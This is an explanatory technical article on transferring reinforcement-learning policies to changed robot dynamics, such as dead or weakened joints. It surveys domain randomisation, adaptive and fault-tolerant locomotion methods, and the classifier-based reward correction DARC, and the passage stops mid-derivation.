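# Transferring reinforcement-learning policies and skills to changed dynamics: broken joints, perturbed bodies and reward correction

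## Training in one simulator and acting in another

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. For robots, most of this practice happens in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage. A controller that does well there can still fail badly once the body or the ground responds differently. A common test case is the ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised hinges. After enough practice, it runs fast and steadily. If one hinge then stops responding, the ant may stagger, circle or tip over under the same controller, even though seven motors still work and a controller trained on the damaged ant could have learned some way to run.

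Off-dynamics reinforcement learning is meant to close that gap by training a controller for the changed world with plentiful experience from the original one and only a little from the changed one. Much of the research simulates both worlds, using a second, altered simulator in place of the real robot.

### One task in two worlds

These simulators advance time in short steps. The state describes the body at one step, mainly through its joint angles and velocities, and the action is the set of commands sent to the motors. Farama Foundation's *Ant* documents a version in which the controller receives 105 numbers and returns eight torques, each between −1 and 1. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps each state to an action or a distribution over actions. The dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities of each next state s′ given the current state s and action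 a.

The reward defines the task. The Farama Foundation's ant receives a fixed bonus for every step in which its body counts as healthy, plus a reward for moving forward, minus penalties for large torques and contact forces. An episode is one run of at most 1,000 steps. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ a little below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

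The half cheetah is a simpler, two-dimensional runner. The older documentation page, Gym's *Half Cheetah*, lists six torques, 17 observed numbers and a reward for distance moved forward. Its episodes never end early, according to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*. Failure therefore looks different in the results for the two bodies, because a cheetah on its back goes on collecting poor rewards until step 1,000, while an ant that tips over can lose the rest of its episode.

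A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward, a starting distribution and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) posed the transfer problem as a pair of MDPs that differ only in their dynamics. Experience is easy to collect in the source domain, and the policy must perform in the target domain. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) kept this definition for its common benchmark but let either domain consist of recorded data. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses the same setup, with a real environment and an imperfect simulator of it.

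The definition requires states and actions to match, so it excludes a robot that gains a camera or loses an entry from its list of motors. It also excludes a new task. A broken joint fits because the policy still sends eight torques, even though one has no effect.

"Broken" has two meanings in this literature, though. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) separates joints that lock or lose much of their range of motion from joints that lose power. With a complete power loss the joint produces no torque and swings freely under gravity and outside loads. For the loss of power there is a compact formula. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint a health value h between 0 and 1 and multiply the commanded torque by it. If the damage stays fixed during an episode,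 then

P_target(s′ | s, a) = P_source(s′ | s, h × a),

where the multiplication runs joint by joint. A dead hinge has h = 0. The formula also exposes an asymmetry: a healthy ant can copy a damaged one by commanding zero torque at that hinge, but the damaged ant cannot copy the healthy one. A joint with a restricted range does not reduce to this formula, because its motor still pushes at full strength until the joint meets its new stop.

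### How a good policy fails

Suppose the policy commands a strong torque at the left front hip to swing that leg forward. In the source simulator, the leg swings and the next action shifts weight onto it. In the target, the leg doesn't move, but the weight shift goes ahead or comes out slightly wrong, and the torso dips. The body is now in a state that was rare in training, so the network has had little practice choosing actions for it. A poor action leads to a less familiar state and then a worse action, so errors can build up without any single step being disastrous.

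Suppose a policy has a constant 1% chance of leaving familiar states at each step. The chance that it is still in them after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a full 1,000-step episode, it is about one in 23,000. For half the runs to stay in familiar states for the whole episode, the chance of leaving would have to be about 0.07% per step. This model is crude because a tilting body is more likely to tilt further, and some runs recover. But it explains why a policy can look fine in a short clip of the damaged robot and still earn a poor return.

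Some loss is unavoidable because a weaker body runs more slowly under any policy, so the useful comparison is between the old policy and a better one on the same damaged body. Eysenbach and colleagues disabled one joint each on a robot arm, a half cheetah and an ant. Policies trained only on the intact robots did considerably worse on the damaged robots than policies trained directly on them.

Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, froze a trained half cheetah policy and weakened all the motors by the same factor. The policy's return was about 3,600, and it rose to about 7,200 when they added a small corrective controller that learned during the run. They do not give the healthy return alongside these figures, so the total loss is unknown, but the frozen policy alone achieved at most about half the return possible with the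 weakened body. Zhang and colleagues found a much wider gap on Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot. With six to eight of its twelve joints degraded, the ordinary policy scored 3.94, while a policy that had trained on such damage and estimated each joint's health scored 40.50.

Changes milder than a dead motor can severely impair a policy. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) restricted the range of certain joints or resized limbs on four standard bodies, and its source policies "barely work" in the altered versions.

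Performance also depends on which joint fails. In *Beyond Topology*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) set one joint of a simulated Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, to zero torque. Their standard policy earned a return of 10.2 with a thigh joint disabled, 4.8 with a hip and 2.2 with a calf. This policy had trained with single-joint failures in 30% of its episodes, so the differences reflect each joint's importance to the gait more than a lack of training on failures.

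### Why errors compound, and why they sometimes do not

Two mathematical results make the story more exact. The first follows one policy from the same starting state under two deterministic sets of dynamics. Let ε be the largest error the dynamics can introduce in a single step, and let L be the largest factor by which a gap between the two runs can grow in a step. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that after t steps the gap is at most

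ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).

The sum depends strongly on L. At L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10, however long the run. After 100 steps, it reaches 100 at L = 1 and about 138,000 at L = 1.1. The same small fault can therefore have little effect on one body but cause another to fail.

The second result, from Kearns and Singh in 2002, concerns returns. In the version given in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026), if the two sets of dynamics differ by at most ε, the expected returns of one policy in the two domains differ by at most 2γR_max ε / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward in a step. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much future return a single wrong transition can affect, and the other reflects the number of steps at which a wrong transition can occur. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 198 R_max. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, returns can't differ by more than 100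 R_max in any case, so the bound guarantees nothing even though the dynamics differ by so little. The policy may still succeed in the second domain.

In practice, policies often do better than such worst cases because of feedback. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes open-loop control, which plays out actions without using the current state, from closed-loop control, which chooses each action from the current state. A closed-loop policy that was never trained with a broken hinge still chooses actions based on where the leg actually is, and its ordinary response to a lagging leg may be good enough.

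*SATA* (2025) tests a walking robot by cutting the maximum torque of its front left leg to 20% for one second. The other legs pushed harder, the robot stayed upright, and its normal gait returned once the torque was restored. This kind of recovery requires the remaining joints to have spare strength and the disturbed states to be close enough to those seen in training for the policy to respond sensibly. Neither condition is safe to assume when a fault lasts the whole episode.

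In the bound on the gap between runs, L is computed from how sharply the dynamics and the policy react, so a more reactive policy only makes L larger, even when it reacts correctly. Work on related problems suggests that the gap depends on the stability of the body and policy together. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) found that the errors of learned simulators soon level off in stable systems and explode in unstable ones. But errors can also grow when the body is stable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs stable systems in which the error of a policy that copies an expert slightly wrongly grows exponentially with the length of the run. The error there comes from the policy rather than from a change in the world, but it passes through the same loop between the two.

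### Changes inside and outside the body

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) divided dynamics shifts into those internal to the robot and those external to it. Dead joints, joints with a restricted range and resized limbs are internal. Their external changes were new walls in a maze and blocks that hit a humanoid from a fixed direction. Friction and gravity are also external, although both affect the robot through its own limbs.

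In the formal problem, each of these changes is a different P(s′ | s, a). This includes pushes, because the chance that a block hits at a given step is part of the next-state probabilities. It no longer holds if the pushes follow a hidden timetable, because the next state then depends on information missing from the current one. A motor that fails halfway through an episode causes the same problem unless the state includes the motor's condition.

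A policy can work around some changes in dynamics but not others. It can learn not to rely on a broken hinge, and it can learn to avoid a wall. Eysenbach and colleagues, for example, rewarded a half cheetah for running in either direction, then blocked the way backwards in the target domain only. Stronger gravity affects every step of every gait, so the policy cannot avoid it. Methods that steer a policy towards behaviour with the same outcome in both domains should therefore handle a broken hinge or a wall more easily than stronger gravity.

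### Comparing whole runs

To say how alike two domains are for a given policy, one has to compare whole runs. A trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, and the trajectory distribution assigns a probability to each such sequence. It is a product, with one factor for the start and two for every step:

p(τ) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

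Here ρ is the starting distribution and π the policy. Now run the same policy in both domains and divide the target probability of a trajectory by its source probability. The starting terms are equal and cancel, and so do all the policy terms. What remains is the product over steps of

P_target(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / P_source(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Only the dynamics terms differ between the source and the target. Suppose a torque lifts a leg clear of the ground 90% of the time in the source but 50% of the time in the target, where the motor is weak. The probability of ten clean lifts in a row is then 35% in the source and 0.1% in the target. Each of these probabilities is a product over the ten lifts. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step adds its own term to the mismatch.

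The KL divergence condenses such a comparison into one number. For distributions p and q it is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two are the same. For the leg, with natural logarithms, the divergence of source from target is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

In the opposite direction it is about 0.51, so the order matters. If the motor is dead and the leg never lifts in the target, the first figure becomes infinite, because the leg still lifts in the source and that outcome has zero probability in the target. The second figure becomes log(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

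For trajectories, with the source first, Liu and colleagues derive the divergence as the expected sum over steps of log P_source − log P_target. The policy does not appear in this formula, but it still affects the result because the average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits. The learner therefore partly controls the size of the mismatch. For example, if one of an ant's hinges is dead in the target, a policy that always commands zero torque at that hinge has a divergence of zero between the two domains, while one that relies on it at every stride has a very large divergence.

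Most methods that exploit this build on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to earn reward while keeping its choices random. At each step it adds α times the entropy of the action distribution, a measure of how spread out that distribution is, to the reward. The weight α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. Given one choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, an ordinary learner always takes the first, while a maximum-entropy learner with α = 1 takes it 73% of the time. Over whole episodes, Eysenbach and colleagues interpret this objective as matching a target distribution in which trajectories that the dynamics allow occur in proportion to the exponential of their total reward. The policy should come as close to that distribution as it can, measured by KL divergence.

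The soft actor-critic algorithm (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018, is the usual way to train policies for robots with continuous torques. It stores past transitions in a buffer and trains one set of networks, the critic, to estimate the return plus future entropy after an action. Another network, the actor, shifts towards actions with high estimates, while an entropy bonus keeps it from settling on one too early. Because SAC learns from stored transitions, it can train on source data whose rewards were changed after collection, as in the 2020 method that corrects the reward with two classifiers.

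## Preparing for damage in advance, from 2012 to now

Before anyone corrected rewards to help a policy transfer, roboticists tried to prepare robots for changed conditions in simulation. Some stored thousands of ways of walking for a damaged robot to search through. Others varied the simulator during training, or gave the policy a memory so it could infer what had changed. Later versions of these methods now keep real four-legged robots walking after a knee fails.

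### Learning where the simulator is right

The transferability approach (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2012) accepts the simulator's errors and looks for behaviour that they hardly affect. The test robot had four legs and eight motors, and two numbers determined its whole gait. The aim was to travel as far as possible in ten seconds. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) report in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that the best gaits found in simulation averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the real robot.

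With so few parameters, they could map the whole space of gaits, using 5,500 trials in simulation and another 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four peaks but the real one had a single main peak, so an optimiser working in the simulator could easily converge on the wrong peak. But many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, so the simulator was accurate enough to use at least in that region.

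A transferability function scores each gait by how closely its real run matches its simulated run. To avoid running 5,500 real trials on every robot, the method estimates this function from about ten. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects candidates, then searches for gaits that travel far in simulation and have a high predicted score. Every 20 generations, the method tests the gait most unlike the rest on the real robot and uses the result to improve its estimate.

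On the real robot, these gaits beat gaits from 20 trials of direct optimisation and gaits developed in simulation and then fine-tuned on the robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* mentions that a gait found by the same approach walked 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. The method lost some distance, as it did not find the best possible result for the robot, which Mouret and colleagues put at about 1.5 m in both simulation and reality.

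### A map of gaits for a damaged robot

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, worked with a six-legged robot that had 18 motors and a depth camera for measuring its own speed. Each gait had 36 parameters, far too many to search on a damaged robot, so they described gaits by six numbers, the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Five levels per leg gave 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait. They searched in simulation for the fastest gait of each kind and stored the results in a map, filling about 13,000 places. The search is long but needed only once for each robot design.

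When the robot detects that it has slowed down, it starts to test gaits from the map. Each gait has a predicted speed, which initially comes from the simulator and is held with low confidence. After a test, the measured speed replaces the prediction for that gait and shifts the predictions for similar ones. For example, if a gait that relies heavily on the middle left leg turns out to be slow, the predicted speeds of similar gaits fall too. The robot next tests a gait that is either promising or still uncertain. The search stops when a tested gait exceeds 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

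Cully and colleagues compared the result with a standard hand-designed gait that moves three legs at a time. The speeds after the search are medians.

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (m/s) | After the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
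| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The standard gait lost roughly 80 to 90% of its speed in the four damaged conditions. The search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to find a replacement, and 95% of searches took no more than 134 seconds. Without the map, the same kind of optimiser, working directly on the 36 parameters, found no gait that worked.

The robot never needs to diagnose the damage. The designer must supply a simulator of the intact robot, a short description of behaviour and a measure of success that the robot can take by itself. The method also assumes that some gait that worked well on the intact body still works well on the damaged one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes the same assumption in a related method, Reset-free Trial and Error, as true mainly of complex robots such as humanoids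 and many-legged robots. A simpler robot may have no such gait in its map.

### Estimating what has changed

System identification means estimating a machine's physical parameters, such as masses and friction, from its recorded commands and movements. Yu, Tan and colleagues built it into reinforcement learning in 2017, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) outlines their method. A policy trains in many versions of the simulator and receives the true parameters as an extra input. A second network learns to predict these parameters from recent states and actions by supervised learning, with the simulator supplying the correct values. On the robot, the policy receives the predictions instead.

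The designer has to list the relevant parameters beforehand, and the simulator must allow each to vary. Even then, the data may not determine them. If a limb swings freely, its acceleration is the torque divided by its inertia, so halving the motor's strength has the same effect on acceleration as doubling the limb's inertia. A network cannot recover both numbers from this motion, but the policy may only need their ratio.

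*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) compared the method with others on a simulated A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12 kg. Friction, payload, motor strength and other parameters had a 1% chance of changing at each step, or about one change a second. A policy that received the true parameters succeeded in 76.2% of episodes. With estimated parameters, the success rate was 56.5%, lower than the 62.4% of a policy trained across the same range with no information about the parameters. The robot walked slightly farther on average with the estimates than with that uninformed policy, 1.17 m against 1.13 m, but fell sooner.

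System identification seems to work better when the parameters it estimates closely match the damage. A recent example is the Cassie policy of Zhang and colleagues, which estimated the health of each joint. It did much better than the ordinary policy, though part of that lead must come simply from having trained on damaged joints.

### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation drops the explicit estimate. Each training episode draws its physical parameters μ at random from a distribution ρ, and the policy maximises its return averaged over all of them:

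E over μ drawn from ρ of [ expected return of π under dynamics μ ].

The real world should then resemble another random draw of the simulator's settings. This requires a simulator with adjustable settings and a guess at how far each real value might be from its default.

Peng and colleagues tested a policy on a real robot arm with seven joints, which had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. During training, they randomised 95 parameters in the simulation, many over wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times. The policy was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It trained on about 100 million simulated steps and never on the real arm.

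The recurrent policy trained with randomisation succeeded in 89% of 28 real trials. Randomisation without memory reached 67% on the real arm. A policy trained in the unmodified simulator failed all ten of its real trials, and succeeded in only 51% of simulated trials once the parameters varied. A memoryless policy must respond the same way in every environment that could produce the current state, whereas a recurrent policy can use earlier observations to adjust, for example by pushing more gently if the puck slides farther than expected. The recurrent network can therefore do some system identification internally, without anyone specifying which quantities to estimate.

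The success rate depended heavily on which parameters were varied. It fell to 64% with the masses held fixed, to 29% with the delay between actions fixed, and to 25% without simulated sensor noise. A designer who considered only the mechanics of pushing would have missed the last two, which had the largest effects.

Randomisation can lower performance even when the ranges are right. Kumar and colleagues attribute their randomised policy's lower performance to overly cautious behaviour, since it has to suit every environment in the range. An ant that must be ready for any of its eight hinges to fail, and can't tell which one has, will probably not rely much on any of them.

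### Training against pushes

A policy can perform well on average across random worlds and still do poorly in a few of them. Adversarial training searches for these bad cases directly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy, the adversary, to apply forces to the robot's body. The adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. The two policies train in turns, starting with the robot's, and each stays fixed while the other improves.

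"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" treats errors in a simulator as extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the contact point that opposes the movement. The designer doesn't need to list the possible errors but must choose where the adversary can push and how hard. On the half cheetah, it pushed the torso and both feet. If the adversary is too weak, the robot learns nothing from it, and if it is too strong, the robot cannot do the task and learning breaks down.

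Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without. When tested without the adversary, the best adversarially trained half-cheetah policy scored 5,444, against 5,093 for the best ordinary one. The gain was similar on a two-legged walker, but adversarial training brought no gain on a one-legged hopper (3,590 with it, 3,614 without). The researchers then changed the torso's mass and the friction of the ground. When friction differed from its training value, the ordinary policies lost much of their reward and the adversarially trained ones lost less, but the paper shows these results only as curves.

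They did not test a broken joint, and it is not clear that their argument covers one. Losing a motor is equivalent to adding a torque that exactly cancels every command to that joint, and an adversary with limited force at the feet and torso cannot generally reproduce this. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) still limits the adversary's force. It trained against disturbances of up to 2.5 in some tests and 5 in others, then raised them to 6 to test beyond the training range.

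### Adapting from recent experience

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a network so that a small amount of new data is enough to adjust it. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to a learned model of the dynamics. The model, with weights θ, predicts the next state. At every step it takes the last M transitions and moves its weights a little in the direction that would have made them more probable:

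θ′ = θ + ψ ∇ (1/M) Σ log P_θ(s′ | s, a),

where ψ is the step size. Ordinary training would choose θ to predict well on average. Here, training chooses θ so that the adjusted weights θ′ predict the next few transitions well. On the half cheetah, both windows were 32 steps long. The controller then uses the adjusted model to score 2,500 possible action sequences, picks its next action, resets the weights to θ and starts again. This relies on the dynamics staying the same across the two windows, which is reasonable for a joint that fails once and stays broken.

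Each training run disabled a random joint of the half cheetah by cutting its torque, or crippled a random leg of the ant. The tests disabled a joint or leg that had always worked in training, or changed the fault mid-run. All methods had the same data, equivalent to 1.5 to 3 hours of real experience. The adaptive models outperformed an ordinary model and a standard policy in every test. When a leg of the ant failed mid-run, they also outperformed a model that had trained on unlimited data from the test condition.

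Nagabandi and colleagues also removed a leg from a small, real six-legged robot whose model had learned from about 30 minutes of random driving on each of three surfaces. The robot followed its path when the model adapted but drifted off when it didn't. Adaptation made little difference when the robot had all its legs and drove on familiar surfaces. For example, its tracking cost for driving straight on carpet was 3.26 with or without adaptation. In a separate experiment with a simulated arm, the model trained on the widest range of forces adapted best to new ones, and the model trained on none adapted worst.

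Kumar and colleagues' Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) adapts to new conditions by changing the policy's input while keeping its weights fixed. In the first of two training phases, the simulator supplies 17 numbers describing payload, friction, motor strength and terrain height, and an encoder compresses them into eight for the policy. The encoder and the policy learn together, so the eight numbers keep the information that is useful for choosing actions. In the second phase, another network learns to predict these eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. This network doesn't need to distinguish a weak motor from a heavy limb if both call for the same response.

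During the second phase, the robot walks using that network's predicted numbers, which are poor at first, while the simulator supplies the correct ones as training targets. If the robot used the correct numbers instead, the network would train only on smooth walking, with no examples of trouble to learn to recognise.

In the same simulated comparison, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, close to the 76.2% possible with the true description. With adaptation switched off, the success rate dropped to 52.1%. A real A1 robot using the full method carried a 12 kg load, equal to its own weight. Without adaptation, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward.

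We can learn little about broken joints from these results. Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength between 0.90 and 1.10 times normal in training and between 0.88 and 1.22 in testing, whereas a dead joint has a strength of zero.

### Damaged legs in 2025 and 2026

Current work on fault-tolerant walking mostly combines these ideas and includes faults in the range of training conditions. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina and colleagues trained a policy for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. At a random moment in each episode, one random joint weakens, at first to 25% of its torque. Whenever the robot copes well with a fault in that joint, the next fault there removes another 1.25 percentage points of torque, so the joint loses all power after 20 successes. As in RMA, a network learns to reconstruct information that only the simulator has, including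 which joint is faulty.

Giving the policy a single past observation, from one fiftieth of a second earlier, brought most of the benefit of memory, and longer histories added almost nothing. Knee faults were generally the hardest to handle, which fits the results of Wei and colleagues on the Go2, where a dead calf joint did the most harm. After a knee failure, the simulated robot often walked on three legs, while after a hip failure it could still use the damaged leg for support. In simulation, it managed stairs and 13° slopes with exact terrain heights as an input. The real robot did not have this input and walked only on flat ground, where it kept going after losing power in a rear knee.

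*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) instead trained a policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels, rather than on the particular damage. The policy can use up to about 18 seconds of its own history, including earlier attempts that ended in a fall. On ten simulated models of existing robots that it had never controlled, it covered an average of 96% of the distance to a goal, against 99% for policies trained on each robot. A recurrent network with the same training covered 37%, so the varied training helped little without an architecture that could use it.

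The damage tests on real robots are more striking, but they are demonstrations without success rates. When the researchers locked a knee of a walking Go2 at a fixed angle, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. The researchers also "locked" the wheels of a rolling robot by setting the motor gains to zero, which would remove the motors' torque, and the robot began to walk instead.

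A few seconds is too long for some bodies to adapt. When the policy had to balance a robot on two legs with no ankle motors, it fell on the first attempt and walked steadily only on the third. Such falls may be unacceptable outside a laboratory, for example on a staircase. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal also report that training took 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot, and that designing the space of random robots by hand could be difficult for other tasks.

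The different memory lengths are consistent with each other. A policy that has trained on dead joints may need only two observations to tell which one has failed, because the joint doesn't move when commanded. Without that training, it has to try different actions, which takes seconds and sometimes makes the robot fall.

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) extends the list of faults to the loss of a front leg, a hind leg or both hind legs, the last of which forces the robot to drag its body. *FT-WBC* (2026) points out that many methods still handle only faults chosen in advance, and that even the more adaptive ones address only walking. A robot with an arm must also keep reaching for objects while it compensates for a faulty leg, and a gait that keeps it balanced may put the object out of reach.

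### When the simulator cannot be varied

Nearly all of these methods require generating many variations of the dynamics in advance. This is sometimes impossible, because the source may be a real, intact robot, a simulator whose physics cannot be accessed, or a collection of old recordings. There may also be no simulator setting that corresponds to the difference between source and target. Mouret and colleagues attributed much of their gap between simulation and reality to contact models that could not reproduce slipping feet. Tuning the friction parameter cannot correct a contact model that has the wrong form.

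These methods also make little use of data from the target. A randomised policy's weights would not change after ten minutes of walking on the damaged robot, and LocoFormer could use only the last 18 seconds. Kumar and colleagues did test a method that tuned the policy's input with 40,000 steps from the test environment. It came last, at 41.7%, but the environment kept changing while it learned. A permanently broken joint would have been a fairer test. Other researchers used target data to alter the actions sent to the simulator (action transformation) or to reward similar behaviour in both domains (mutual alignment transfer learning).

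The transferability approach had already shown that about ten real trials were enough to learn which gaits to trust when the simulator could not be fixed. But it gave each gait a single score, and its gaits had only two parameters. A neural network policy has thousands, so ten scores would provide very little information about which policies to trust. Looking at single transitions yields far more information from the same ten trials, because an episode of 1,000 steps allows 1,000 comparisons between what happened in the target and what would have happened in the source.

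## 2020: correcting the reward with two classifiers

Eysenbach and colleagues built these step-by-step comparisons into the reward. Their method, domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers (DARC), trains a policy in the source domain but lowers the reward for transitions that would be unlikely in the target. An ant that practises with eight working hinges loses reward whenever it relies on the hinge that does not work in the target, so it learns to run without it. Two domain classifiers determine the size of the penalty. Each is a network that estimates whether a piece of recorded experience came from the source or the target.

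Eysenbach and colleagues first presented DARC in a 2020 workshop paper. The full version, at the ICLR conference in 2021, added a proof that the policy will be near-optimal in the target under certain conditions.

### Deriving the correction

For transfer, the trajectory distribution that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning aims to match has to use the target dynamics:

p(τ) = (1/Z) × ρ(s₀) × Π P_target(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)).

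The product and the sum run over the steps of the episode, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory has a high probability if the target dynamics readily produce it and its total reward is high. But the policy practises in the source, where its trajectories follow

q(τ) = ρ(s₀) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) P_source(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

DARC seeks the policy that minimises the KL divergence of q from p, which is the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over trajectories from the source. The starting terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

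log q(τ) − log p(τ) = Σ [log π + log P_source − log P_target − r] + log Z.

The policy has no influence on log Z. The average of −log π is the entropy H of the action distribution. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

E over source trajectories of Σ [r + H + Δr],

where the reward correction is

Δr(s, a, s′) = log P_target(s′ | s, a) − log P_source(s′ | s, a).

Where the two domains behave alike, Δr is zero and the objective is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with α = 1.

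The torque in the earlier example lifts a leg 90% of the time in the source and 50% of the time in the target. A successful lift in the source gets a correction of log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59. A failed lift gets log(0.5/0.1), or +1.61, because failure is more common in the target. The average correction, weighted by how often each outcome happens in the source, is −0.37, the negative of the KL divergence calculated earlier. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the exact correction can never raise a policy's expected reward. At best, a policy can avoid a penalty by choosing actions for which the divergence is zero.

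The derivation adds Δr to the task reward with a fixed weight of one, so the scale of the task reward matters. Multiplying every task reward by ten reduces the correction's relative weight to a tenth. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight according to how much the policy exploits the difference between the domains, but leave this for future work.

### Two classifiers in place of a model

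A simulator can produce a next state but usually can't give its probability, and for a damaged robot the probabilities are unknown. DARC needs only the ratio of the next state's probabilities in the two domains, which a binary classifier can supply. This avoids having to learn a model of each domain and compare their predictions. For the ant in these experiments, such a model would have to predict 111 numbers at every step.

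The transition classifier receives the state, action and next state, and it estimates the probability that they came from the target. Bayes' rule relates this probability to the dynamics:

p(target | s, a, s′) = P_target(s′ | s, a) × p(target | s, a) / p(s′ | s, a).

The same equation holds with "source" in place of "target". Dividing one by the other removes p(s′ | s, a), and taking logarithms gives

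Δr = log [p(target | s, a, s′) / p(source | s, a, s′)] − log [p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a)].

The last term comes from the state-action classifier, which predicts the domain without the next state. Δr therefore measures how much the next state adds to the evidence about the domain. Eysenbach (2020) explains in *Maintaining the illusion of reality* that the next state should give no additional information about whether the robot is in the source or target domain.

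Without the state-action classifier, DARC would penalise the policy for reaching states and taking actions that are rarer in the target data, as well as for differences in dynamics. Suppose a certain posture and command make up 4% of the source data but only 1% of the target data, because the damaged ant seldom reaches that posture. If the next state is equally likely in both domains, the right correction is zero. In an even mixture of the two datasets, however, the odds that this transition came from the target are 1 to 4, so the transition classifier alone would give a correction of log(1/4), or −1.4. The state-action classifier gives the same odds, and subtracting its term brings the correction back to zero. If the next state were half as likely in the target as in the source, the transition classifier's odds would be 1 to 8, the state-action classifier's would still be 1 to 4, and the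 correction would be log(1/2), or −0.7.

Both classifiers have two hidden layers of 256 units and learn by minimising cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which penalises a network for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. Eysenbach and colleagues added the transition classifier's output to that of the state-action classifier before converting the sum to a probability. The transition classifier's own output then represents the correction directly, and the same information about states and actions does not have to be learned twice.

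### The training loop

Training repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the source and store the transitions.
2. For every ten steps in the source, run the policy for one step in the target and store that transition separately.
3. Draw a batch from each store and update both classifiers.
4. Draw source transitions and add the current estimate of Δr to their rewards.
5. Update the policy on these transitions with SAC, the algorithm for continuous torques described earlier.

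The policy never trains on target transitions, which are used only to train the classifiers. The classifiers don't use rewards, so nobody has to measure the reward on the damaged robot. But the damaged robot has to run each new version of the policy, including early ones that may make it fall.

Collecting one target step for every ten source steps also requires far more target data than the transferability approach, which used about ten real trials. A million source steps require 100,000 target steps, or 100 full episodes if the ant never falls.

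Eysenbach and colleagues usually trained on the uncorrected reward for the first 100,000 steps, which made DARC slightly more stable. On the robot arm this phase lasted 200,000 steps because of a typo, but later runs showed that its length made little difference. They also added random noise to the classifiers' inputs. Without this noise, a classifier can memorise the target transitions, because there are so few of them, and indicate a difference in dynamics where there is none.

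### One dead joint

The effect on a broken robot is easiest to see with a single joint at position x that receives a command u. In the source,

x′ = x + u + ε,

where ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². In the target the joint is dead, so x′ = x + ε. The next position has the same spread in both domains, but its distribution is centred on x + u in the source and on x in the target. The constants in the two normal densities cancel, and the correction is

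Δr = [(x′ − x − u)² − (x′ − x)²] / (2σ²).

In the source x′ − x equals u + ε, which turns this into −(u² + 2uε) / (2σ²). Since the noise averages zero, the mean correction is

−u² / (2σ²).

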